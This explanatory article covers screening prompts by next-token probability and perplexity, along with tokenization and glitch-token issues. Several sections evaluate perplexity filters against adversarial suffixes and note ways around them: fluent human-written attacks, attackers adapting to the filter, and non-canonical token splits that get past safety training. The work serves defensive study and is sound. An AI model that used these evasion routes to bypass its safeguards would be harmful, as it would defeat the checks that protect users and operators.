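# Flagging invalid prompts by low next-token probability

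## How a language model scores a prompt and when the score becomes a flag

Given the beginning of a passage, a language model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. A chat system uses these probabilities to write its answers one piece at a time. The model can also compute them for a prompt that a user wrote, so an operator can score prompts before the model answers and flag the improbable ones. Researchers have tried this on garbled input, on prompts unlike the training data, and on attacks, especially adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an automated search finds and an attacker appends to a request to make a model comply.

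Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, trace the mathematics of next-token probability to Andrey Markov, who in 1913 computed how probable a vowel was after one or two given letters in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Mathematicians call the probability of passing from one unit to the next a transition probability. In language models, it is usually called next-token probability.

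### From tokens to perplexity

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of a word. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, breaks an unfamiliar word into smaller tokens from its vocabulary, down to single letters if necessary, so it can represent any word. At each position, the model produces a next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Scoring an existing text means looking up the probability of the token that actually comes next at each position.

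The chain rule of probability combines these entries into a probability for the whole text. For a prompt of tokens x₁ to xₙ, with the bar meaning "given",

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The rule is exact, but the product shrinks very fast. Ten tokens of probability 0.1 each have a joint probability of one in ten billion, and a few hundred of them give a number too small for a computer to store in the ordinary way. Programs therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its next-token probability:

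s(xₖ) = −ln P(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

A token's surprisal, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 at probability 1, 2.3 at probability 0.1, and 13.8 at one in a million. A token can have a low probability because the model spread its prediction over thousands of acceptable tokens, as before a surname, or because it concentrated its prediction on a few tokens and a different one followed. Next-token entropy measures this spread, so it helps distinguish the two cases.

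Total surprisal grows with length, so a long ordinary prompt would look worse than a short strange one. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over the tokens before converting back:

perplexity = exp[(s(x₁) + … + s(xₙ)) / n] = P(x₁, …, xₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity can be read as a count of equally likely options. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a language of three words: red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any string. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue". This reading fails on strings to which the model gives low probability, which are the strings a screen is meant to find, because their perplexity can exceed the size of the vocabulary. On "blue blue blue blue red" the second model's perplexity is about 6.6, more than twice the 3 that blind guessing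 would give.

### What each probability depends on

The simplest model that uses context is the bigram model, which looks only at the previous token and can be built by counting. Jurafsky and Martin use an example from the Berkeley Restaurant Project, a 1990s dialogue system that answered questions about restaurants. In its 9,332 recorded sentences, "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "i" is 0.33. The query "i want english food" has five transitions, including those from the start of the sentence and to its end, with probabilities 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68. Their product is 0.000031, which gives a perplexity of about 8.

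The step from "want" to "english" accounts for nearly two thirds of that query's total surprisal. The query is valid, and the low probability reflects the corpus, in which people in Berkeley asked for Chinese food about six times as often as English food.

Given "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", a bigram model predicts the next word from "beautifully" alone. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current large language models, predicts each token from the entire prefix, meaning all the text before it. A bigram screen can flag two words that rarely appear together, but it gives a good score to nonsense in which every neighbouring pair is common. A transformer can give a low probability to a sentence that is fluent by itself but does not follow from the text before it. The prefix can also make a token more probable. An odd product code is usually improbable the first time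 it appears and much less so the second, since the model can copy it from earlier in the prompt.

A plain bigram model gives a probability of zero to any pair of words that never occurred in its training text, and calculating perplexity then requires dividing by zero. To avoid this, builders of such models apply smoothing, which moves a little probability from frequent pairs to unseen ones. A transformer's output step gives every token some positive probability, so its perplexity is always finite, at least in principle.

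Scoring a prompt with a transformer takes one forward pass, a single run of the text through the network, without generating an answer. According to Hugging Face's *Glossary*, models of this type usually read the whole sentence at once, while a mask hides the later tokens from each position. The pass therefore yields one prediction after the first token, another after the first two, and so on to the end. Looking up the probabilities of the prompt's actual tokens in these predictions takes almost no extra computation.

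The first token is the exception, because nothing precedes it. Jurafsky and Martin supply the missing context by putting a start symbol in front of every sentence. Without one, the first token has no score, so the example code in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* averages over one token fewer than it feeds in. In chat systems, the template (the fixed markers that separate the system's instructions from the user's turn) serves as the start symbol. The average must exclude the template's own tokens, though, because the software inserts them and they can score very low. In the sample prompt scores in *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, from the chip company FuriosaAI, the template word "system" has a log probability of −11.96, or about six in a million, and ranks below 8,062 other tokens.

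GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, can take in at most 1,024 tokens. If an operator cuts a longer prompt into separate pieces and scores each from scratch, the tokens early in each piece have little context, so their surprisal rises. Hugging Face measured this effect by using a large version of GPT-2 to score the same standard set of Wikipedia articles in two ways. Perplexity was 19.44 with separate pieces and 16.44 with overlapping pieces, which left at least 512 tokens of context for nearly every prediction. A threshold fitted to one procedure is therefore not valid for the other.

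### The mean, the worst window and the worst token

Averaging makes prompts of different lengths comparable, but it also dilutes the effect of a single improbable token. A prompt of ten tokens, each with probability 0.1, has a perplexity of 10. If the probability of one token falls to 0.000001, the perplexity rises to about 32. In a prompt of 100 tokens, with the other 99 still at 0.1, the same improbable token raises the perplexity only to about 11. Hardly any threshold could separate that from the perplexity of 10 without the improbable token.

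Averaging also dilutes a longer stretch of improbable text, though less. Suppose that 20 consecutive tokens among the 100 have a probability of 0.0001 each, roughly as they would if a garbled string were attached to an ordinary request. The whole prompt has a perplexity of about 40, while a window of ten tokens inside the garbled part has a perplexity of 10,000. Windowed perplexity uses this difference by computing perplexity over short stretches and taking the highest as the prompt's score.

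| Prompt of 100 tokens | Whole-prompt perplexity | Worst ten-token window | Least probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| One at 0.000001 | 11 | 32 | 0.000001 |
| Twenty in a row at 0.0001 | 40 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |

The last column shows the problem with using the least probable token as the score. This ranks the prompt with one odd token as worse than the prompt with twenty, even though a typing error, a rare surname or a part number can produce a single odd token. Most long prompts from ordinary users probably contain one. The windowed score puts the two prompts in the more useful order, by a factor of about 300, because a high score requires several improbable tokens close together. Increasing the window length from one token to the whole prompt moves the score from that of the least probable token to the ordinary mean.

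Every window length has drawbacks. A ten-token window barely reacts to a single corrupted token, so it suits garbled strings better than isolated defects. If windows do not overlap, their starting points also matter. Twenty improbable tokens in a row always fill at least one block of ten, but ten in a row can be split evenly between two blocks, and the worst block then has a perplexity of about 316 instead of 10,000. Scoring a prompt by its worst window also makes false alarms more likely for long prompts. Suppose one ordinary window in a thousand exceeds the threshold by chance. A ten-token prompt has one window and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. A 1,000-token prompt has a hundred windows and, if they exceed the threshold independently, a chance of about 9.5%.

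### Setting the threshold

The screen flags a prompt when its score exceeds a threshold. Operators usually set the threshold from a sample of benign prompts, meaning prompts from ordinary users that contain no attack. They score the whole sample and pick the value that only, say, 1% of the scores exceed. This requires no examples of bad prompts, the ones the screen is meant to catch. It keeps the false-positive rate, the share of benign prompts flagged, at about 1% as long as future benign prompts resemble the sample. Measuring recall, the share of bad prompts flagged, does require examples of bad prompts. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged.

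Some researchers set the threshold without fixing the false-positive rate in advance, so they have to measure that rate afterwards. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, used the highest score among plainly worded harmful requests. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tuned their threshold on a labelled mixture of attacks and ordinary prompts.

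A threshold chosen on one collection of texts can fit another poorly, as *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper tests a defence that screens product listings and web passages for additions meant to push an item up in rankings made by a language model. One component computes perplexity under GPT-2 in windows of ten tokens. The researchers chose its threshold, 20,000, together with those of two other components, using 1,437 honest texts and a set of attacks and aiming for at most 1% false positives. On a second collection, of 429 honest product descriptions and 1,776 strings that other researchers had optimised by machine, it flagged one of the honest descriptions (0.23%) and 22% of the strings. A threshold set for 1% false positives on that collection would have been about 8,757, though this figure is uncertain because 1% of 429 descriptions is only about four texts.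 The garbled window in the table above, at 10,000, would be flagged at this lower threshold but not at 20,000.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most target prompts at a given threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random target prompt scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means that every target outranks every benign prompt. Papers often report it as the headline result because it needs no threshold. In the same experiment, Yu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.92 on the optimised strings, but the carried-over threshold caught 22% of them. With the threshold refitted, recall at 1% false positives ranged from 23% to 63%, depending on which model the strings came from.

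These figures are compatible because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use. As an extreme example, if every attack scored higher than 92% of benign prompts and lower than the remaining 8%, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts would catch none of the attacks.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) evaluates several kinds of detectors on both how they rank prompts and how they decide which to allow or block. It emphasizes low false-positive rates because real traffic is often mostly benign. For example, suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks, and a screen has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, figures that would look excellent in most papers. The screen catches 90 attacks but also flags 999 benign prompts, so about eleven of every twelve flags are wrong.

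### Which model does the scoring

The scoring model can be the model that will answer the prompt or a separate, usually much smaller one. Jain and colleagues scored prompts with the chat models they were defending, each with about seven billion parameters. Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, and Yu and colleagues later used its smallest version, which has 124 million parameters.

If the answering model also scores the prompt, the system gets the scores from a pass it has to make anyway, and they reflect how familiar the prompt is to the model that will answer it. The drawback is that the threshold is specific to that model, so the operator has to refit it whenever they replace the model. The share of prompts that pass also varies between models, even when the thresholds are set the same way. Jain and colleagues ran five models on the same ordinary instructions and set each threshold by the same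 rule, and the windowed filter let through 84% of the instructions with one model and 98% with another.

A small separate model takes little computation to run, stays the same when the answering model changes, and can stop a prompt before the large model runs. But its probabilities reflect its own training data. If that data was mostly English web pages, the small model can assign a low probability to a prompt in another language or in code, even though the answering model handles it easily.

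Perplexities from different scoring models are also not directly comparable. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing them unless the models have identical vocabularies, because perplexity depends on the number of tokens. If two models both give a passage a total surprisal of 60 nats, the perplexity is about 20 for a model that splits the passage into 20 tokens and about 7 for one that splits it into 30. Perplexity can also differ widely between models with the same vocabulary. On the same *Wall Street Journal* text, Jurafsky and Martin report a perplexity of 962 for a model that uses no context, 170 for one that uses the previous word and 109 for one that uses the previous two words.

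A scoring model with a different tokenizer also misses any oddity in how the answering model's tokens divide the text, because it receives the prompt as plain text and splits it by its own rules. Detecting such defects requires scoring with the answering model or another model that has the same tokenizer.

Operators often can't choose which model scores the prompt. Access to a commercial model usually runs through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving answers, and the API may not expose prompt probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide the company has since archived, describes a setting that returns the log probability of each output token. Those probabilities score the answer, so they come too late to screen the prompt. OpenAI's current reference, *Create chat completion*, adds that support for parameters differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning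 models. Operators who run an open model themselves have more options. The serving software vLLM can return the log probability of each prompt token, and a reply in the forum thread *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?* names perplexity among the uses. FuriosaAI, whose software follows the same conventions, lists scores for generated tokens as part of the OpenAI standard and scores for prompt tokens as a vLLM extension. Someone who builds on a closed model without that extension has to score prompts with a second model.

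### Three meanings of "invalid"

An invalid prompt can be malformed, out-of-distribution or adversarial. These categories overlap (a garbled suffix can be all three), but each calls for a different response. An operator might return a malformed prompt with an error message, answer an out-of-distribution one with less confidence, and pass a suspected attack to a guard model, a separate classifier that judges whether a prompt or answer is unsafe. A low probability is also a different kind of evidence in each case.

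A malformed prompt breaks a rule of form. Its bytes may be corrupt, its words scrambled, or its tokens arranged in a way the tokenizer would never produce from normal text. Low probability is indirect evidence of these faults. Training text is mostly well formed, so a sentence usually scores far higher than the same words in random order. But a common error, such as "their" for "there", may lower the score only slightly because it occurs often in real writing, while a correct but rare chemical name may score very low. If the rule can be written down, checking it directly gives better evidence than any probability.

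A prompt is out-of-distribution for a model if it is unlike the data the model was trained on, so the same prompt can be out-of-distribution for GPT-2 and routine for the model that answers. Low probability is closest to direct evidence here, because training on next-token prediction makes the model's probabilities an estimate of how its training text is distributed. Jurafsky and Martin compare a model of Shakespeare with a model of the *Wall Street Journal*. Both are models of English, but their sample sentences share hardly any phrases, and either would predict the other's text poorly. Low probability is still imperfect evidence, because the digits of a telephone number are hard to predict even though the web is full of telephone numbers, and highly repetitive text can be easy to predict even when it is of an unfamiliar kind. Likelihood ratios and typical sets are meant to correct for this.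 Whether a prompt is out-of-distribution also has no bearing on whether it deserves an answer. Jurafsky and Martin give tweets in African American English and Nigerian Pidgin as examples of text whose word patterns differ from those of mainstream American English, and a screen fitted to edited prose would be more likely to flag such text.

An adversarial prompt is one that somebody built to make a model misbehave, so it is defined by its purpose and effect rather than its wording. Automated searches that optimise only for compliance tend to produce gibberish, because nothing in that objective favours fluent text. Low probability can therefore be strong evidence of an attack built this way, but it may be no evidence of one that a person wrote in plain sentences. Alon and Kamfonas found that the human-written attacks in their data had perplexities like those of regular text. Unlike typing errors,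 attacks can also be adapted to evade a filter. Anyone who knows that improbable text is flagged has a reason to look for attacks with a higher probability, so recall measured on last year's attacks may overstate what the filter will catch next.

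## Malformed token sequences and under-trained tokens

A low next-token probability normally means that a token is rare in its context. But some malformed token sequences contain a transition that provably never occurs in the training data.

The proof rests on the fact that a tokenizer always splits the same text in the same way, even though its vocabulary would allow other splits. Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, give a small example. The vocabulary is "c", "a", "t", "at" and "cat", and the tokenizer always takes the longest token that matches the start of the remaining text. It splits "catt" into cat|t. The sequences c|at|t and c|a|t|t spell the same thing, but the tokenizer never outputs them. Phan and colleagues call a token sequence t an invalid encoding if decoding it to text and encoding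 that text again gives a different sequence:

encode(decode(t)) ≠ t

Other papers call the tokenizer's own split canonical and every other split of the same text non-canonical.

### Why some transitions are impossible

A model trains on the tokenizer's output, so a sequence can appear in its training data only if the tokenizer produces it from some text. The longest-match tokenizer never produces an invalid sequence, even at the start of a longer text, because it works from left to right and later text can't make an invalid split valid. When it reaches "cat", it takes the whole word whatever comes next.

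Most current models use byte-pair encoding instead, which starts from single bytes and applies a fixed, ordered list of merges, each joining two neighbouring tokens into a longer one. Suppose a text starts with "cat" and its finished tokenization has a boundary right after that word. No merge crossed the boundary, so the merges to its left ran as they would have on "cat" alone and produced the canonical split. The same holds for any prefix that ends at a token boundary, so no text has a tokenization that starts with an invalid sequence.

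The sequence c|at therefore has probability zero in the training data, and so does the step from "c" to "at". In c|a|t, the first impossible step comes one token later, at "t", because the tokenizer splits "ca" into c|a. After the first impossible step, the next-token probability is undefined because it would be zero divided by zero. A perfect model of the data would assign infinite surprisal to one token of a malformed prompt, and could assign any scores to the tokens after it.

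Real systems don't always meet the conditions of this proof. Some developers skip merges at random during training, so the model sees several splits of the same word, and the probability is then no longer zero. Phan and colleagues note that this is uncommon for large models because it slows training. Most tokenizers also cut the text into chunks before merging, and the position of a cut can depend on later characters. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the tokenizer of OLMo2, an open model. Two single-space tokens in a row are invalid because the tokenizer has a token for two spaces, but they become valid when the digit 0 follows.

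### The probability that trained models give them

A transformer never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so training can only reduce the probability of next tokens that would make the sequence invalid. To measure the remaining probability, Hayase and colleagues masked these tokens and rescaled the other probabilities to sum to 1. This can't raise the loss (the average surprisal on real text), because the actual next token is never masked and rescaling can only increase its probability.

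On English text from OLMo2's training corpus, masking impossible tokens lowered the one-billion-parameter model's loss by about 0.0003 nats per byte, from 1.05614 to 1.05585, and the seven-billion-parameter model's loss by about 0.0002, from 0.79235 to 0.79214. At roughly four and a half bytes per token, this implies that the models put an average of about 0.1% of their probability on impossible tokens at each step.

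Researchers disagree about whether such amounts matter. Hayase and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Chirkova and colleagues that found them negligible, and later work that concluded the opposite. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the most probable tokenization of a Wikipedia text is often non-canonical. Text length may explain part of the disagreement. If a model puts 0.1% probability on impossible tokens at every step, a 1,000-token text sampled from it has about a 63% chance of containing at least one.

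For a screen, the probability the model gives a particular bad transition matters more, and it varies widely. After "Hello wor", the smaller OLMo2 model gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005. The tokenizer never produces that transition, yet its surprisal of 7.6 nats is unremarkable. A valid step in the previous section's restaurant query had a probability of 0.0011. A threshold strict enough to catch "ld" would also flag many ordinary names and part numbers. In an example that Vieira and colleagues give for GPT-2, however, the impossible step has a probability of 0.0000005, or 14.5 nats.

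### Prompts cut in mid-word

Invalid sequences usually arise when software joins pieces of text that it tokenized separately. This happens whenever a model continues a prompt directly, because the software tokenizes the prompt before the model adds its own tokens, so no token can cross the end of the prompt. If the prompt ends inside what would normally be a single token, the natural continuation becomes impossible. Vieira and colleagues call this the prompt boundary problem.

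Vieira and colleagues give GPT-2 the prompt "Hello, worl", which the tokenizer splits so that the final "l" is a separate token. The obvious next letter is "d", but GPT-2's training data encoded " world" as one token, never in these pieces. The model's most likely continuation turns the prompt into "Hello, worlwide". GPT-2 has still learned the phrase, because when they compared all the token sequences whose text begins with "Hello, worl", the one containing " world" as a single token held 98% of the probability.

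A space at the end of a prompt can have the same effect. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gives " one" a probability of 0.98. If the prompt already ends with a space, the probability of "one" falls to the 0.0000005 mentioned above.

The prompt "Hello, worl" is tokenized canonically, so a check that runs before the model answers will pass it. The sequence becomes invalid only when the answer completes the word.

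Ending a prompt in the middle of a token can make a model's predictions much less accurate. Hayase and colleagues cut English documents at random points and had the smaller OLMo2 model predict the next character. It was right 29% of the time when they tokenized the cut text directly, and 82% of the time when they added up the probabilities of all valid token sequences that fit the text. With Chinese text and a small Qwen3 model, the second method raised accuracy from 33% to 53%. Chinese has no spaces between words and its tokens can span several words, so a prompt can end inside a token even when it ends with a complete word. On Python functions cut at random points, the same method raised the share of completions that passed their tests from 57% to 82%.

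An older remedy, token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and has the model generate a replacement that begins with the same letters. It fails on "Hello, worl" because the most probable token beginning with "l" after " wor" is "l" again. Chat systems mostly avoid the problem because the template puts a marker between the user's text and the answer, so the answer doesn't have to finish the user's last word.

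Changing the tokenizer also produces non-canonical input. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, note that developers sometimes prune or replace a model's vocabulary after training, so the model then receives the same text as different tokens. They also cite Geh and colleagues (2025), who found that some non-canonical tokenizations of harmful English requests get past a model's safety training.

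### An exact test without a model

An operator can test for an invalid encoding directly from its definition, by decoding the token sequence to text, encoding the text again and comparing the two sequences. This test requires no language model or threshold. It catches the "ld" after "Hello wor" as reliably as a transition that scores a thousand times lower, and it never flags a canonical prompt for containing a rare surname.

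For byte-pair encoding, the test can also locate the fault. Hayase and colleagues show that a sequence is valid exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens is valid, so a program can check the pairs one by one. Exceptions such as the OLMo2 spaces also require checking the surrounding text, and the result doesn't apply to Unigram and WordPiece, two other common tokenization methods. In a chat prompt, it is safest to test each stretch of text between the template's markers separately.

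The test is useful only when the model receives prompts that are already tokenized or joined from separately tokenized pieces. If the server tokenizes a plain-text prompt in one pass, the result is always canonical. The test also cannot detect scrambled words or corrupted text, since every string of letters has a canonical split, and only a probability score has a chance of finding those.

When a sequence fails, the operator rarely has a reason to reject the prompt. They can pass on the re-encoded version, which has the same text but uses the token split the model was trained on. Re-encoding also removes any advantage an attacker gained by choosing an unusual split.

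### Whether models mishandle "impossible" input

Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, inferred from the zero-probability argument that models may not function as expected on invalid encodings, since these never appear in training. This turned out to be mostly too pessimistic for instruction-tuned models.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three such models on questions from 20 benchmarks. They kept the text the same but split it at random into smaller tokens, and then into single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi later ran a similar experiment with six tasks in 27 languages. The table gives the average share of its normal performance that each model lost.

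| Model | Experiment | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Zheng and colleagues | 7% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zheng and colleagues | 12% | 21% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Zheng and colleagues | 27% | 38% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 10% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 11% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 24% | 41% |

Some results were much worse than the averages. OLMo-2 fell from 77% to about 40% on a set of school science questions. Llama-3.1's performance dropped about twice as much in the multilingual experiment as in the mostly English one, though the tasks also differed. Ghosh and Jyothi found that performance dropped most in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many small pieces. The splits in both experiments are far more extreme than any that careless joining would produce, and performance generally fell as the pieces became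 smaller, so one bad join in a prompt probably does very little harm. All the models in the table are fairly small. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, stronger models were more robust, which suggests that larger models would be too, but neither experiment tested that.

A non-canonical split can even improve a model's accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues split code into single characters, Llama-3.1 chose the right description of the code 83% of the time, up from 69%. Its accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 37% to 70% when they grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left, as the tokenizer does. A screen that rejected every provably impossible sequence would have blocked these prompts too.

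Models without instruction tuning do much worse. Given a question split into single characters, the base versions of OLMo2 and Llama-3.1 wrote text in which less than a third of the words were correctly spelled common English words. Zheng and colleagues think that both kinds of model process oddly split text as if it were misspelled. A base model continues in the style of its prompt, so it misspells words too, while a tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the question looks like. In their experiments, separating the user's turn from the answer was a key part of this. That fits with the prompt boundary problem, which causes errors where a model continues the prompt directly.

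### Glitch tokens

Under-trained tokens, usually called glitch tokens, make a model fail on a prompt that is canonical and looks normal to a person. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) studied 7,895 of these tokens from ten models.

The usual explanation for under-trained tokens is a mismatch between the tokenizer and the training data. Developers build the vocabulary from a sample of text and then train the model on a corpus that may differ from it. A forum user's name that is common in the sample can get its own token, but if the developers later filter out that forum, the token hardly ever appears in training. Byte-pair encoding can also create tokens that go unused in training. A tokenizer that builds "cat" by joining "c" and "at" needs "at" in its vocabulary, but if the corpus contains "at" only inside "cat", the model never receives "at" as a token. A model represents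 each input token by a list of numbers, called its embedding, and learns useful values for these numbers from texts that contain the token. Without such texts, the values stay close to random and give the rest of the network little information about the token.

Next-token probability is a weak detector of glitch tokens. A glitch token should usually score low, because it was almost never the correct next token in training. But rare names that the model handles without trouble also score low, and one improbable token barely changes the perplexity of a long prompt. The score also doesn't depend on how the network processes the glitch token, because the model computes a token's probability from the tokens before it. Any disruption the glitch token causes can show only in the probabilities of later tokens, and if it is the last token in the prompt, there are no later tokens to score.

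The published detectors use signals other than low next-token probability. Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) looks for unusual activity in the network's intermediate layers. GlitchMiner comes closest to a probability score. According to the summary in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), it searches the vocabulary for tokens that produce high next-token entropy, which it uses as a sign of uncertainty.

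Searching the vocabulary for glitch tokens makes more sense than scoring each prompt, because the vocabulary is fixed. An operator can search once per model and then check incoming prompts against the resulting list. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes repairing prompts by local retokenization, which gives the model the same text in other tokens. The encode-and-compare test would flag the repaired prompt because its tokenization is non-canonical, but would pass the original prompt containing the glitch token.

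## Whether models answer improbable prompts worse

A glitch token can ruin an answer while barely changing the prompt's perplexity. A model can also answer well despite giving the prompt a very low probability. An operator who rejects improbable prompts to avoid bad answers assumes that such good answers are rare. Researchers have tested this assumption on word puzzles, paraphrased instructions, machine-generated nonsense and documents unlike the training data. The results depend largely on whether they consider the probability of the prompt or of the answer.

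### Improbable prompts and improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. For most of them, such as reversing a list of words, sorting, counting letters, multiplying or decoding a cipher, a simple procedure gives the right answer whatever the words or numbers are. Someone who knows the procedure should do about as well on unusual text as on ordinary text. McCoy and colleagues predicted that the models would do worse on unusual text, because their abilities came from learning to predict the next word of internet text.

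Several of the tasks used three sets of sentences. The most probable set came from a news site and included "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The middle set had some words swapped for unlikely but grammatical ones, so that example became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" The least probable set contained the middle set's sentences with their words shuffled.

The best-known result is for rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, and 13% when it was a shuffled one. The prompts were about equally improbable in both cases, so this isn't evidence that improbable prompts fail. Enciphered text looks like random letters whatever sentence is behind it, and McCoy and colleagues used GPT-2 to check that the inputs had similar probabilities. The answers differed in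 probability, but a perplexity screen runs before the model answers, so it would give similar scores to the messages GPT-4 decodes well and the ones it decodes badly.

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an answer given a prompt is proportional to

P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

Only one answer fits an enciphered message, so a perfect model would rule out every other answer, however probable its wording. A real model judges the fit imperfectly, which leaves several candidates, and it then favours the one with the most ordinary wording. GPT-4's mistakes fit this account. In one message it changed "otters" to "others", which suited the sentence better. With rarer ciphers it sometimes produced a famous quotation unrelated to the message.

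To test the effect of prompt probability separately, they reversed some tasks so that the models had to encode the three sets of sentences instead of decoding them. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy at the two ends of each range.

| Task | Which text varied | Most probable | Least probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Restoring reversed sentences | Answer | 97% | 53% |
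| Decoding Pig Latin | Answer | 83% | 28% |
| Forming acronyms | Answer | 76% | 67% |
| Encoding rot-13 | Prompt | 21% | 11% |
| Giving a person's birthday | Prompt | 99% | 23% |

The prompt's probability had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4 when it reversed sentences, encoded Pig Latin or formed acronyms. In counting, the effects went in both directions and were mostly tiny. For example, GPT-3.5 counted letters better than emojis, while GPT-4 did slightly better with emojis.

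Rot-13 also allows a direct comparison of input and output probability, because shifting letters 13 places forward or back in a 26-letter alphabet gives the same result. GPT-4 got 51% right when converting cipher text to ordinary English and 21% right when converting ordinary English to cipher text. A perplexity screen would rank these two requests in the wrong order, since GPT-4 does better on the one that contains gibberish.

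Birthdays are the exception, because a model can't work out a birthday from a name. It has to have learned the date in training, and it has had fewer chances to do so for people who are seldom mentioned on the web. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for the singer Carrie Underwood but not for Jacques Hanegraaf. This is the clearest case in which a rare prompt leads to a wrong answer, but even here perplexity would be a poor way to flag the prompt. Suppose a 30-token question contains a four-token name, and the other 26 tokens have a probability of 0.1 each. The perplexity is about 14 if the name's tokens have a probability of 0.01 each and about 25 if they have a probability of 0.0001 each, and neither value is unusual for ordinary text. The name is also a problem only if the model has to recall something about the person, so it does little harm when the user pastes in a biography and asks for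 a summary.

The experiments also varied how common the task was, which greatly affected accuracy. GPT-4 applied the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula (multiply by 9/5 and add 32) correctly 33% of the time, but never got the right answer when told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. The two prompts differ in only a couple of numbers, so their perplexity would be nearly the same.

These percentages are out of date. McCoy and colleagues asked for answers without step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy on such puzzles has risen since. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the work with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. It did much better than GPT-4 on many of the tasks, but its accuracy at decoding a shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It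 also tended to use more reasoning tokens on improbable answers in all four tasks they tested. The gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. For example, o1-preview scored 100% on acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% on acronyms from the second letters. A gap reappeared when they made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with the same letter.

The o1 experiments varied the answers and the tasks but not the probability of the prompts, so they don't show whether the weaker prompt effects persisted. The experiments on oddly split text in the previous section offer some later evidence, since instruction-tuned models kept most of their performance on input far less probable than normal text.

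### Perplexity and the wording of an instruction

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, tested the link between a prompt's perplexity and its success more directly. They noticed that small changes in wording could greatly affect accuracy. OPT, an open model with 175 billion parameters, sorted news articles by topic correctly 41% of the time when asked "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71% when asked "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" They suspected that a model does better with phrasing that appeared often in its training data, and used low perplexity as a sign of such phrasing.

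For each of nine tasks, they wrote a few instructions and used software to paraphrase them into about a hundred or more wordings. They combined each wording with 1,000 inputs and compared the average perplexity with how well the model did. For the seven classification tasks, the table shows the correlation between perplexity and accuracy across wordings. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy falls in a straight line as perplexity rises, and 0 would mean that there is no linear relationship.

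| Task | OPT (175 billion parameters) | Bloom (176 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Encyclopedia topics | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Grammatical or not | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |

Most of the correlations have the predicted sign, but few are strong, and their median is about −0.28. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so perplexity typically explains about 8% of the differences in accuracy between wordings, and at most 59%. OPT showed the opposite pattern on film reviews under a finer measure than accuracy, the probability it gave to the correct label. That probability tended to rise with the wording's perplexity (a correlation of 0.35).

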